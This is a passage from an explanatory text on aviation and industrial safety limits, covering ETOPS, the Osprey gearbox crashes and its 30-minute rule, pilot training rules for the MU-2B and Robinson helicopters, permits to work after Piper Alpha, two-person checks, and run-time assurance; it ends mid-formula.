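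An aircraft may need an airport within reach even when all its engines are running well. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure, the aircraft would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where jets burn far more fuel per mile. Between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it could then reach neither its destination nor its starting point, and could not recover without an airport along the way. Partly for this reason, the 2007 rule extended ETOPS to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

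The formula also can't be checked by counting accidents. For a twin-engine aircraft, 250,000 engine-hours are 125,000 flight hours, in which about 0.0003 double failures would be expected at the 0.02 rate. That is too few to observe, so the estimate rests entirely on multiplying the failure probabilities of the two engines, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

### Air Transat flight 236

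On 24 August 2001, a single fuel leak on the right side stopped both engines of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon. The crew did not realise that fuel was leaking, and they opened a valve that let fuel from the left side drain out through the leak. The aircraft glided to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone on board survived.

The FAA discusses this landing, without naming the flight, alongside a 1983 landing by another twin that had taken off with too little fuel. It calls both outcomes "extremely lucky". The ETOPS limit had little to do with either outcome. By the glide figures in the A320 checklist, an airliner at 35,000 feet can cover somewhat less than 90 miles without engines, while a 180-minute approval lets it fly more than ten times that far from an airport.

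The calculation also changes if both engines can fail from the same cause. Suppose that one engine failure in a hundred comes from something that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both is then at least 2λ × 0.01, which at the 0.02 rate is 4 in 10 million per flight hour, about 170 times the figure for independent failures. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but even at one failure in a thousand, shared causes would account for most of the risk. The shared-cause risk does not depend on diversion time, so cutting the limit from 180 minutes to 120 would barely reduce the total.

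Remedies therefore have to target the shared causes. ETOPS maintenance programmes restrict "dual maintenance", the same work on both engines at the same visit, so that one mechanic's mistake can't disable both. The 2007 rule also added an alert that must warn the crew when the fuel will not last to the destination, while there is still enough to divert. The alert must also account for leaks. On Flight 236, it might have let the crew land with an engine running. But for approvals up to 180 minutes, the FAA exempted twins of already certified types, so much of the existing fleet could keep flying without the alert.

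### The Osprey's gearbox

The V-22 Osprey has an engine and a large rotor at each wingtip. Each engine turns its rotor through a *proprotor gearbox*, and a shaft connects the two sides so that one engine can drive both rotors if the other stops. An Osprey can therefore survive an engine failure, much as an airliner can. But the gears that turn each rotor have no backup, and the aircraft can't fly on one rotor.

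The gears are made of X-53 steel, which sometimes contains tiny impurities, or *inclusions*, where cracks can start. The Navy's review counted 22 gears that had cracked this way since 2006, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*. Investigators found an inclusion about 1.4 mm long and 0.3 mm wide in one gear.

A damaged gear usually sheds metal chips into the oil before it breaks. Detectors in the gearbox catch the chips, try to burn them off, and send the pilot a "chip burn" alert.

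On 29 November 2023, the crew of an Air Force Osprey received six of these warnings during an exercise off Japan. The pilot disregarded some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025). After a further alert to land as soon as possible, the crew turned towards the airport on Yakushima island. During the final approach, a gear in the left gearbox broke, and the aircraft rolled left and fell into the sea about half a mile from the coast, killing all eight people on board.

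The Air Force's accident board blamed both the gearbox and the pilot's failure to divert earlier. *Deadly Delay* (2024), a review of the board's report by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, links the delay to low awareness of the risk and a commitment to finishing the flight.

That low awareness was only partly the crew's fault. Diana Moldafsky, a director at GAO, told Congress that, according to the accident investigation, the program office had not passed on the findings of its earlier gearbox assessments (Moldafsky, 2026, *Osprey Aircraft*). The pilot therefore lacked the best information about where the actual boundary lay when he was judging how long he could keep flying.

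### Thirty minutes from a landing site

NAVAIR, the Navy command that runs the Osprey program, grounded the whole fleet in December 2023. CBS News reported that when NAVAIR let the aircraft fly again in March 2024, it added inspections and new limits on how crews could fly. The best known limit requires an Osprey to stay within 30 minutes of a place to land. The Congressional Research Service gives the aircraft's maximum cruising speed as 255 knots, so in still air it can fly at most about 128 nautical miles in that time.

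The limit resembles ETOPS, but an airliner that loses an engine continues on a sound one, while an Osprey with a chip warning continues on the gearbox that is breaking up. The Osprey's crew can't know how long the gearbox will last, and NAVAIR's public announcements include no failure rate that would yield the 30-minute figure.

The limit also helps only if the crew turns back early enough. The accident board's criticism of the pilot in the November 2023 accident implies that he could have landed elsewhere in time. The crew decided too late, so a nearby runway alone would not have saved them. The services therefore paired the 30-minute limit with a stricter rule about landing after chip warnings, which leaves less of that decision to the pilot.

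Accounts differ on where the limit applies. The Cipher Brief's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks* describes a limit on flights over water. The Congressional Research Service applies it to flights in general, saying that by May 2024 every variant had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. The general version is better supported, since the research service repeats it in several places and never makes an exception for land. The difference is fairly small in practice, because airfields are usually closer together over land and an Osprey in trouble there can land in a field like a helicopter, while over water it has to reach a coast or a ship.

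In December 2024, NAVAIR added a limit based on how many hours an aircraft's gearboxes had flown. Mechanics had to check each gearbox, and an aircraft with one *below* a certain number of hours came under extra restrictions (NAVAIR, 2024). These restrictions last until the gearbox passes that number or mechanics fit an upgraded one.

NAVAIR did not explain why it trusts an old gearbox more than a new one, but the likely reason is that inclusions are in the steel from the day it is made. A gear with a dangerous inclusion tends to crack early, so one that has survived many hours probably doesn't have one. The Osprey's clutch, by contrast, wears out and starts to slip, so the Navy replaces clutches that have flown more than 800 hours. A single age limit for the whole aircraft would therefore be wrong for one of these two parts.

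NAVAIR kept the hour threshold, the number of affected aircraft and the extra restrictions secret for security reasons. This may be justified for a military aircraft, but it means outsiders can't judge how much margin the restrictions leave. The ETOPS thresholds, by contrast, are public, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### The failure of 20 November 2024

On 20 November 2024, an Air Force Osprey was on a training flight in New Mexico, a few hundred feet above the ground, with one of its pilots requalifying after the long grounding. Within a few seconds, and with no earlier warning of metal chips in the oil, the crew received warnings that oil pressure in the left gearbox was falling and that the gearbox and left engine were failing.

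An impurity had started a crack in one of the gears, and a section with eight teeth had broken off and gone through the gearbox housing. It left a 12-by-6-inch hole, and the oil ran out. The broken gear also damaged the oil pump's drive. Within 13 seconds the crew decided to land, and they landed hard in a cattle pasture. The damage came to nearly $2.8 million, but nobody was seriously hurt.

The 30-minute limit did not save them because it depends on a warning well before the failure, and none came. In a January 2024 risk assessment, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes from the accident report, the program had already described a crack or hole that produces no chips. According to the assessment, the gearbox could quickly lose its oil, its gears could seize, and the rotor could lose power. Nobody knows how long the left gearbox would have kept turning, but it would be rash to count on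 30 minutes.

The aircraft's design also helped. The broken gear cut off the left engine, but the right engine kept both rotors turning, and the aircraft flew for as long as the crew needed. Officials had believed the Osprey could keep flying without this gear, so they had not classed it as one whose failure alone could bring down the aircraft.

The crew also needed very little time, because the ground was close and flat enough to land on. If they were at 300 feet and descended at 500 feet per minute, they would reach the ground in 36 seconds, or about 50 including the time to decide. From 8,000 feet, at 1,500 feet per minute, the descent would take more than five minutes. Over the sea, 25 minutes from the nearest airfield, the same crew would have been within the 30-minute limit but would have had nowhere to land right away. Being low was a disadvantage for Flight 1549, because its height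 gave it time to glide. But an aircraft that still has power and may soon lose it takes longer to land from higher up.

The crew decided quickly because their squadron had a culture of "getting the aircraft on the ground," which investigators attributed to new procedures and greater awareness of the risk. That culture let them act without fully understanding what had failed. They had in effect made the decision before the flight, as airline crews do with V1.

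To cover such a failure reliably, a limit would have to keep the Osprey within about a minute of a landing place. This would rule out nearly all flight over water, including supply flights to aircraft carriers, the main job of the Navy's version. The services have accepted this part of the risk.

The cases so far can be sorted by how much warning the crew gets:

| Failure | Warning before the loss | Does a limit on distance help? |
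|---|---|---|
| One engine of an airliner stops | Usually none needed, since the other engine can run for hours | Yes |
| Both engines of an airliner stop | A glide of some minutes | Only within gliding distance of a runway |
| An Osprey gear sheds chips (November 2023) | Repeated chip warnings | Yes, if the crew turns back early |
| An Osprey gear cracks without chips (November 2024) | Seconds | Hardly |
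| The Osprey's clutch slips and grabs again (June 2022) | Almost none | No |

The last row refers to a crash in California that killed five Marines. Clutches on both sides slipped and re-engaged, and the crew lost control of the aircraft at low altitude. According to Nieberg (2026), in *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul*, most of the Osprey's gearbox failures have happened during take-off, when crews could abandon the flight or land quickly. The two mid-flight failures, in 2022 and 2023, killed 13 people.

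### What the limit costs

The Navy bought its version of the Osprey, the CMV-22, to carry people, mail and cargo to aircraft carriers. The CMV-22 has a stated range of 1,150 nautical miles, but under the 30-minute limit it can cross a gap of at most about 255 nautical miles between two landing places, even if the carrier counts as one of them. The Navy therefore kept flying its ageing C-2 Greyhounds, the propeller aircraft that the Osprey was supposed to replace.

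Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's Ospreys were fit to fly a mission just over 30 percent of the time in fiscal 2024. The aircraft were grounded for several months of that year and also have chronic maintenance problems, so the 30-minute limit can't be the only cause of the low rate.

A restriction meant to protect crews from a bad gearbox can also leave them less prepared for other hazards, because they fly less and get less practice. GAO found that a shortage of aircraft for training made it harder for aircrew to build experience and added to the safety risk.

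That matters because most of the Osprey's accidents do not start in the gearbox, so even a perfect limit for gearbox failures would not address most of the causes. Of the 242 causes the services reported for serious Osprey accidents, Moldafsky counts 138 as human error in operating the aircraft and 73 as failures of the airframe, engine or other systems.

### The reviews of December 2025

GAO and NAVAIR each published a critical review of the Osprey in December 2025. GAO found that serious Osprey accidents in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were 36 to 88 percent more frequent than each service's average for the previous eight years. Over the decade to 2024, the Air Force's version had 11.55 worst-class accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.65 for all Air Force aircraft. The Marine Corps's version had 2.56, slightly below the average for Marine aircraft.

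Under a 180-minute ETOPS approval, twin-engine airliners may have up to four engine shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours. The Air Force's Ospreys had accidents at almost three times that rate, counting only those that involved a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million in damage. The comparison is rough, because the Air Force has only about 50 Ospreys and flies them on difficult missions. But it shows that the Osprey is far from the reliability that allowed airlines to fly twins three hours from an airport.

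GAO describes the Osprey's 28 long-unresolved risks as "serious" and "medium", while press reports refer to "catastrophic" risks. The terms come from different scales in the military standard. "Catastrophic" describes severity alone, while "serious" and "medium" combine severity with probability.

Both descriptions can therefore be right about the same risk, though not about all 28. The Cipher Brief reports that eight of the open risks were potentially catastrophic, with a median age of ten years. Moldafsky told Congress that only one other Navy or Marine Corps aircraft had more unresolved catastrophic risks, and that the Osprey's catastrophic risks had been open the longest on average.

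NAVAIR was equally critical of its own program, concluding in a review quoted by The Air Current that people had often identified risks without working to resolve them. According to The Cipher Brief, seven of the 12 worst accidents in the previous four years involved failures of parts that the program had already identified as major problems.

The V-22 Joint Program Office's slides, *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026), give a more favourable account, reporting 29 catastrophic risks eliminated since 2006 and 176 completed safety changes to the hardware. The two accounts are compatible, since a program can close many risks while the hardest ones stay open for a decade.

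GAO also criticised how the services share information. They held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. The program's risk assessment process left out maintenance workload and crew experience because the individual services were responsible for them. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's five recommendations, but the status page of GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

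### New gearboxes, and whether the limit still stands

The triple-melt steel for the new gears is melted an extra time to remove impurities. Defense One (2025) reported that the program manager expected this to reduce inclusions by about 90 percent. If cracks fell in proportion, there would have been about two since 2006 instead of 22.

The services are therefore also fitting sensors that monitor the gearbox's vibration. Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reports an order for 73 sets, intended to find deteriorating parts before they fail. The present chip detectors can't detect a cracked gear that sheds no chips, like the one in November 2024. The new sensors might, but it isn't yet known whether they would do so early enough.

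Mechanics installed the first of the new gearboxes in January 2026, and the manufacturer was delivering 12 a month. The three US services have 429 Ospreys with two gearboxes each, so replacing all 858 at that rate would take almost six years. A Marine Corps general told Congress in February that all Ospreys would have the new gearboxes by 2027, but 12 a month would equip only about 144 aircraft, a third of the fleet, by the end of that year. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* gives January 2033 for the end of the Marine Corps's transition, which fits the delivery rate much better.

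The date for lifting the restrictions has slipped too. Officials first hoped for mid-2025 and then for 2026. After the February 2026 hearing, Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* (2026) gave December 2027. At the present rate, two-thirds of the fleet would still have the old gearboxes by then, so NAVAIR would have to speed up production or rely on old gearboxes that have flown long enough for it to trust them.

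NAVAIR already seems to be doing the latter. When the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush* left Norfolk on 31 March 2026, it carried three Ospreys with what the commander of its air wing called "essentially fully matured" gearboxes. He said that many of the restrictions no longer applied to those three (McDonald, 2026, *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*), but he did not say whether the 30-minute limit was one of them.

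As of October 2026, NAVAIR is not known to have lifted the limit for the whole fleet. It most likely still applies to most Ospreys, and it stops applying to individual aircraft as their gearboxes mature or mechanics replace them. An Osprey's range over the sea may therefore depend for some years on the history of its two gearboxes, so a planner who needs to reach a distant ship has to know which aircraft is available.

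## Limits on who may perform an operation

Many envelopes also restrict who may perform an operation, because what a crew can recover from depends partly on who they are. The Osprey crew in New Mexico survived because there was a pasture beneath them and they decided within 13 seconds to land in it. A slower or less prepared crew might have died there.

There are three reasons to limit who may perform an operation. Some operations require *skill*, because an untrained person couldn't recover from a failure. Some require *authority*, because someone has to know what else the action affects, have the power to refuse it, and answer for the result. Others require *independence*, so that a second person can catch the first one's error.

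Each reason for limiting who may perform an operation needs its own test. A check flight can show whether a pilot can handle a failed engine, but a skills test like this can't show whether a manager knows that a mechanic has taken a valve off a pump. Flying hours don't measure independence either, because two skilled pilots who learned the same bad habit won't correct each other.

### The Mitsubishi MU-2B

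Regulators license most pilots for broad classes of aircraft. For jets and large aircraft they also require a *type rating*, an extra qualification for one model. The United States did not require one for the Mitsubishi MU-2B, a small twin-engine turboprop, although the plane is harder to fly than most aircraft of its size.

Mitsubishi designed the MU-2B in the 1950s to cruise fast and still use short runways. Its wings are small for its weight, with flaps along their full length to make slow flight possible. The flaps leave no room for ailerons, the hinged panels that most aeroplanes use to roll, so it rolls by raising plates on top of the wing. The standards of the time did not require Mitsubishi to show that the aircraft could complete its take-off climb on one engine, as the FAA (2006) noted when it proposed new rules for MU-2B pilots.

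Habits that are good in other aircraft can be dangerous in the MU-2B. On an instrument approach, pilots normally lower the landing gear early so that the aircraft is stable well before the runway. When FAA test pilots did this in an MU-2B on one engine, the extra drag often slowed it below a safe speed. The FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008) therefore has pilots on some approaches leave the gear up until they are sure of landing. One commenter called this procedure dangerous and contrary to accepted practice, and an experienced pilot new to the aircraft would think much the same.

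The FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report* (2005) put the MU-2B's fatal accident rate at about 2.5 times that of similar aircraft, and its rate of fatal losses of control during emergencies at seven times theirs. The comparison group included King Airs, Conquests and Cheyennes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). But the FAA had no estimate of flying hours and divided accidents by the number of registered aircraft, so a type that flew more would look more dangerous. In air taxi and cargo work, three other types had worse rates by the same measure.

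The FAA concluded, as it had in two earlier reviews, that the MU-2B met the standards under which it was certified, but the people flying it had changed. Corporations had largely stopped using the aircraft by the mid-1990s, and it passed to cargo operators and private owners, who more often flew at night or alone, and often had less training. In 2004 and 2005 it had 12 accidents, which killed 14 people.

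The 2008 rule was only the second time the FAA had written training rules for a particular model that needed no type rating, according to AIN (2008). Its main requirements were:

- A pilot needs 100 hours in command of multi-engine aeroplanes before commanding an MU-2B.
- Every MU-2B pilot takes an initial course once. Pilots with 50 hours in command of the aircraft in the past two years, or 500 in total, may take a shorter one.
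- Every pilot then trains again each year and has to demonstrate proficiency.
- Instructors need 2,000 hours in command, including 300 in the MU-2B, and 50 hours of recent experience in the past year.

Many pilots objected to the fixed number of training hours and wanted to train until they were proficient. The FAA kept both the minimum hours and the final check. This seems right, because a pilot could attend all the hours without becoming proficient, or pass a single check on a good day. The FAA also refused to give credit for earlier courses. It had reviewed 23 training programmes and found that many taught techniques that contradicted the flight manual.

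Fatal accidents fell sharply after the rule took effect in April 2008. AIN (2016) compared roughly eight years on each side:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 16 | 3 |
| Non-fatal accidents | 4 | 5 |
| Deaths | 35 | 12 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the drop in fatal accidents. If each of the 19 accidents had been equally likely to fall in either period, the chance of three or fewer happening after the rule would have been about 1 in 450. The number of deaths is less informative, because seven of the 12 deaths came from a single crash in Quebec in March 2016.

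It's harder to say how much of the fall was due to training, because the same rule also required a standard checklist and, with some exceptions, a working autopilot for pilots flying alone at night or on instruments. The FAA preferred its own rule to a type rating partly because a type rating would not have required the checklist, the autopilot or the yearly training. The rule may also have worked by driving some people away. The FAA estimated that yearly training would cost about $10,000 for a pilot who had not been training before, and an owner who flew only occasionally might have sold the aircraft rather than pay that.

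The amount of flying probably fell too, since a recession began at about the same time, but it would have had to fall by about four-fifths to explain the whole change. The US register listed 397 MU-2Bs in 2005, and AIN (2010) still put the fleet at more than 350. The FAA had also acted after two unusually bad years, when some improvement would normally follow anyway, but a comparison over eight years reduces that effect.

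Some claims for the rule go further than this evidence supports. FLYING compares eight accidents since the rule with 119 accidents and 257 deaths over an earlier 20-year period. The periods differ in length, and between them the FAA ordered design changes for flight in icing conditions, which had been involved in many of the worst crashes. FLYING's *The Human Factor* (2011) adds that the MU-2 had an excellent record in Europe, where pilots needed a type rating, and says the rating requirement was the only difference. This suggests the requirement helped, but European owners may also have used the aircraft for different work.

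The whole package probably prevented most of the fatal accidents, with training as a large but unmeasured part of it. The FAA's *MU–2B Series Airplane Training Requirements Update* (2016) moved the requirements into the permanent operating rules. Fatal crashes have continued. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a private flight that crashed near Copake, New York, in April 2025 after a missed approach, killing six people. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, was still relying on that preliminary report in May 2026.

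### The Robinson R22 and R44

The earlier training rule covered two light helicopters, the two-seat Robinson R22 and the four-seat R44. Each has two rotor blades that tilt like a see-saw on top of the mast. In normal flight the body hangs from the rotor, so it tilts when the rotor tilts. If the pilot pushes the nose down sharply, the helicopter becomes nearly weightless (*low G*) and the body stops following the rotor. The rotor hub can then strike the mast, and the rotor may come off or hit the cabin.

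The rotor can also slow down too much. The FAA's *Robinson Helicopter R–22 and R–44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2024) distinguishes low rotor speed, where the emergency begins, from rotor stall, where the helicopter becomes unrecoverable. The pilot has to notice and correct the falling speed before the rotor stalls, and in such a light helicopter may have only a second or two to do it.

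Since 1995, nobody has been allowed to fly either model without ground training on these hazards. A pilot in command of an R22 needs either 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in the R22, or ten hours of training in the R22 and an instructor's written approval. Pilots who qualify through the training must pass a review every year until they meet the 200-hour and 50-hour requirements. A student needs 20 hours of training in the model before flying it solo, and the approval to fly solo lasts 90 days. Anyone carrying passengers must have flown the same model recently.

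The original rule also required pilots to practise recovering from low G in flight with an instructor. Within months, the FAA banned anyone from deliberately causing low G in these helicopters because the manoeuvre was too dangerous. The two requirements contradicted each other until 2024, when the FAA removed the flight exercise and kept the subject in ground training. Pilots now learn to avoid low G but study the recovery only in theory, so examiners cannot test in flight whether they could perform it.

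The accident evidence is weaker here than for the MU-2B. The FAA says that R22 and R44 accidents have "declined markedly" since 1995, but it gives no accident counts or flying hours. The rule was also part of a wider programme to address design and operating problems, and the low-G ban came in the same year. The R44 had only recently entered service, so it had little earlier accident history for comparison. The decline is consistent with effective training, but the training's effect can't be separated from that of the other measures.

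### Qualified for one airport

Some limits on who may perform an operation apply only in certain places. Under US airline rules, some airports, such as Eagle in Colorado and Innsbruck in Austria, count as special because of high ground, obstacles or complicated approach and departure procedures. A captain may fly there only if, in the past 12 months, the captain or co-pilot has landed and taken off there as a member of the crew, or the captain has studied the airport using approved pictures or video.

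The rule lifts this requirement when visibility is at least three miles and the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above certain minimum altitudes. A crew that can see the mountains needs less prior knowledge of where they are. The envelope therefore depends on the person, the place and the weather, and the same captain may be within it in the morning but outside it by evening if the weather worsens.

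The qualification is easy to check but a weak test of skill. One visit in calm weather counts as much as ten in storms, and a visit by the co-pilot counts even if the captain has never been there. It shows that someone on board is familiar with the airport, but not that the crew could clear the hills there after an engine failure.

### Permits to work

In a refinery or on an oil platform, a fitter may know exactly how to replace a valve and still cause a disaster by doing it at the wrong moment. The danger comes from what other people are doing with the same pipes. Companies control it with a *permit to work*, a document that authorises a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time. A typical permit goes through five steps:

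1. *Request.* The person in charge of the job describes the work, the equipment, the hazards and the time needed.
2. *Isolation.* Operators shut off the equipment from pressure, electricity and chemicals, lock the valves and switches, and test that nothing dangerous remains inside.
3. *Issue.* A person responsible for that area checks the isolation, looks for conflicts with other jobs, and signs. The person doing the work signs to accept the conditions.
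4. *Handover.* If the work runs past the end of a shift, the outgoing staff tell the incoming staff what is unfinished and what condition the equipment is in.
5. *Return.* The workers sign that they have finished. The responsible person inspects the equipment, removes the locks and puts it back into service.

The person who issues the permit needn't be able to do the job. What matters is whether they know the state of everything the job touches, and whether they can refuse without suffering for it. Even a very experienced engineer is the wrong person to sign if nobody has told them about the other permits. (Approval gates for software agents depend on the same two conditions.)

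The destruction of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, shows what can happen when that knowledge is missing. On 6 July 1988, the day shift took one of two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid, out of service. Contractors removed the pump's safety valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. They couldn't refit the valve by evening, so the job's permit was suspended overnight.

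At about 9.45 p.m. the other pump stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew that a separate permit covered an overhaul of the first pump and that this work had not really begun, so they believed they could safely put the pump back into use. According to the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, they almost certainly did not know that the safety valve was missing. Condensate escaped around the plate and exploded at about 10 p.m. The explosions and fires killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

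Several of those involved had died, so the inquiry had to infer part of this sequence. Its findings about the permit system are more certain. Staff kept suspended permits in an office away from the control room, the system did not reliably link two permits for the same pump, and nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover. The paperwork contained the information that would have stopped the restart, but the people making the decision didn't have it. A lock on the pump's isolation valves, with the key held until the permit was closed, would have alerted them to the unfinished job even after a poor handover.

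A company can reasonably require several signatures to start a dangerous job, but it should let one person stop it. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with Piper Alpha and kept producing for some time after the first explosion. Cullen concluded that their senior staff had not been prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

### When a second person checks

The US military's *two-person rule* forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. The rule protects against both mistakes and sabotage, but only if the second person understands what the first is doing.

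A calculation with invented figures shows how much a checker helps. Suppose a worker makes a serious error in one task out of 100, and a careful checker misses one error in ten. Then one task in 1,000 goes wrong. If the checker looks only half the time and otherwise signs without looking, 5.5 tasks in 1,000 go wrong. If the worker also relies on the checker and becomes twice as careless, the figure rises to 11 in 1,000, slightly worse than the 10 in 1,000 for one careful worker with no checker.

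Checks by several people can all fail, even with nuclear weapons. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have verified the missiles before take-off. One member of the bomber's crew inspected only the side carrying missiles without nuclear warheads. The paperwork listed all the missiles as unarmed, and each person who accepted it made the next one more confident.

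The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A16A0032* describes the 2016 MU-2B crash in Quebec. The pilot had met every requirement of the US rule and had repeated the training nine months earlier. He invited another licensed pilot, who wanted to help but didn't know the aircraft, to sit beside him. During the descent he spent time explaining the systems and the radio to his companion. The aircraft reached the start of the approach about 100 knots too fast and 1,500 feet too high, and neither man suggested abandoning the approach.

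The pilot had asked his companion to help keep the speed above 120 knots. It fell to 99 knots, close to a stall, and when the pilot applied full power, the aircraft rolled more than 70 degrees. He levelled the wings about 150 feet above the ground, too low to stop the descent.

In 2008, the FAA considered when a second pilot could take the place of a broken autopilot. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wanted to allow any pilot with suitable general ratings, but the FAA insisted on the full MU-2B training. The pilot in the right-hand seat in Quebec had the general ratings but no MU-2B training. The flight was legal because the autopilot worked, but he was in a poor position to challenge the pilot who was teaching him.

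A better test of a checker is how many errors they catch. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the screeners find. A company can similarly plant harmless errors in permits. It can also have two people work out an answer separately before comparing answers, so that the second can't just agree with the first.

### The weakest kind of control

The usual objection to these limits is that they all rank with training and procedures, at the bottom of the order of remedies. A qualification records what someone could do on the day of the test. People forget, get tired, and do things they know to be wrong. The Quebec pilot had told his companion about the minimum speed less than an hour before he let the speed fall below it.

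The objection is strongest when a device could do the same job, as a lock could have done on Piper Alpha. It also applies when a failure leaves less time than a person needs to respond, or when nobody can safely practise the recovery. Low G in a Robinson helicopter is such a case, and holding a licence is weak evidence that a pilot would survive it.

Some recoveries depend on judgement that no available device can provide. After an engine failure, a helicopter pilot has to choose a field to land in, and a permit issuer has to notice that two seemingly unrelated jobs use the same pipe. Limiting who may perform these operations is justified if the person has enough time to act and someone can test their skill under realistic conditions.

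In FAA tests, an autopilot greatly reduced the workload of a pilot flying an MU-2B alone. But pilots may have to switch it off in icing, and the most frequent and deadly MU-2B accidents had been uncontrolled descents during or after flight in suspected icing. So the FAA also requires pilots to show that they can fly the aircraft by hand.

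## Automatic enforcement of a limit

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, a computer in the F-16 rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

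A training requirement could not have saved an unconscious pilot. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the incident to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, well-verified mechanism overrides whoever or whatever is in control when a limit is about to be crossed. A limit enforced this way ranks with engineered devices in the order of remedies.

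### Four parts and one proof

A run-time assurance system has four parts. The main controller does the ordinary work, and it can be a pilot, a complicated program or a neural network. A run-time monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross the limit. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. A switch sends the machine either the main controller's command or the fallback's.

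The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name *Simplex*. They wanted to let engineers try new control software on a working machine, with older, simpler software ready to take over.

Let F be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. F is usually smaller than the recoverable set, because it includes only the states that this particular fallback can handle. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the main controller's next command would produce. If that state is in F, the switch lets the command through. If it isn't, the fallback takes over and, by the definition of F, keeps the machine inside F. A machine that starts in F therefore never leaves it.

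Engineers have to prove that the fallback works from every state at which the switch can occur. This proof holds however the main controller behaves, so they don't have to prove that controller correct and can replace it without repeating the proof, which is a large practical advantage when software changes every few weeks.

Engineers can compute F in advance, but the number of grid points explodes, as it does for the recoverable set. They can instead simulate the fallback during operation. Before each command, the computer predicts the path the machine would follow if the fallback took over one step later, and checks that this path ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car being parked or a small aircraft circling at a safe height. This requires simulating one path at a time instead of mapping every state, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

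Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which even the fallback can be unverified. A planner proposes escape paths, and the monitor accepts only those it can check. If the planner fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last accepted one to its end.

The proof also depends on accurate measurements, a realistic model and a switch that works in time. A bad main controller can still cause accidents by triggering the fallback too often. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 activations. With a main controller that triggers it once every 10,000 flight hours, the combined system fails once every 10 million hours. With one that triggers it every ten hours, the system fails once every 10,000 hours. Commercial aviation generally requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so even the better controller would need a fallback that fails at most once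 in 100,000 activations.

### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM's first edition of a standard for this method, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly about unmanned aircraft but allows a person to be the main controller or the fallback. An appendix treats the pilot of a crewed aircraft as the unverified component, because a licence does not cover every way a person can fail.

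The standard distinguishes an outer line, which the system must never cross, from an inner line, where the fallback takes over. Crossing the outer line means that run-time assurance has failed. Designers have to leave enough margin between the two lines for the system to detect the problem, choose a fallback, start it, switch to it and complete the recovery.

Designers must also work out the system's *coverage*, the states in which some monitor can detect the problem and some fallback can deal with it:

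*coverage = (states the monitors cover) ∩ (states the fallbacks cover)*

Suppose a drone's monitor needs satellite navigation, and the drone's only fallback is a parachute that needs 50 metres of height to open. The system protects the drone only above 50 metres and where the satellite signal is good. ASTM forbids relying on it anywhere else, so the enforcement system has its own operational envelope.

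ASTM adds a fifth part, an *input manager*, which checks the data before the monitor and the fallback use it. It discards impossible values and compares measurements with one another. The standard advises designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller.

If the fallback returns control to the main controller as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may steer straight back to the limit, and the machine then jerks as control switches back and forth between them. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in charge until a further condition holds. The F-16's system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

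### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

*Control barrier functions* allow a gentler intervention than, for example, sudden full braking in a car. A filter changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early and much-cited account of the method.

The designer first chooses a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

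*choose the command closest to the one requested, such that dh/dt ≥ −α(h)*

The term dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero. This lets *h* fall quickly when the machine is far inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge. At the edge *h* can't fall at all, so the machine can't leave the set. The simplest choice of function multiplies *h* by a constant, also written α.

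A car approaching a wall makes a good example. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the strongest braking available. The car needs *v*² ÷ 2*b* to stop, so a suitable function is
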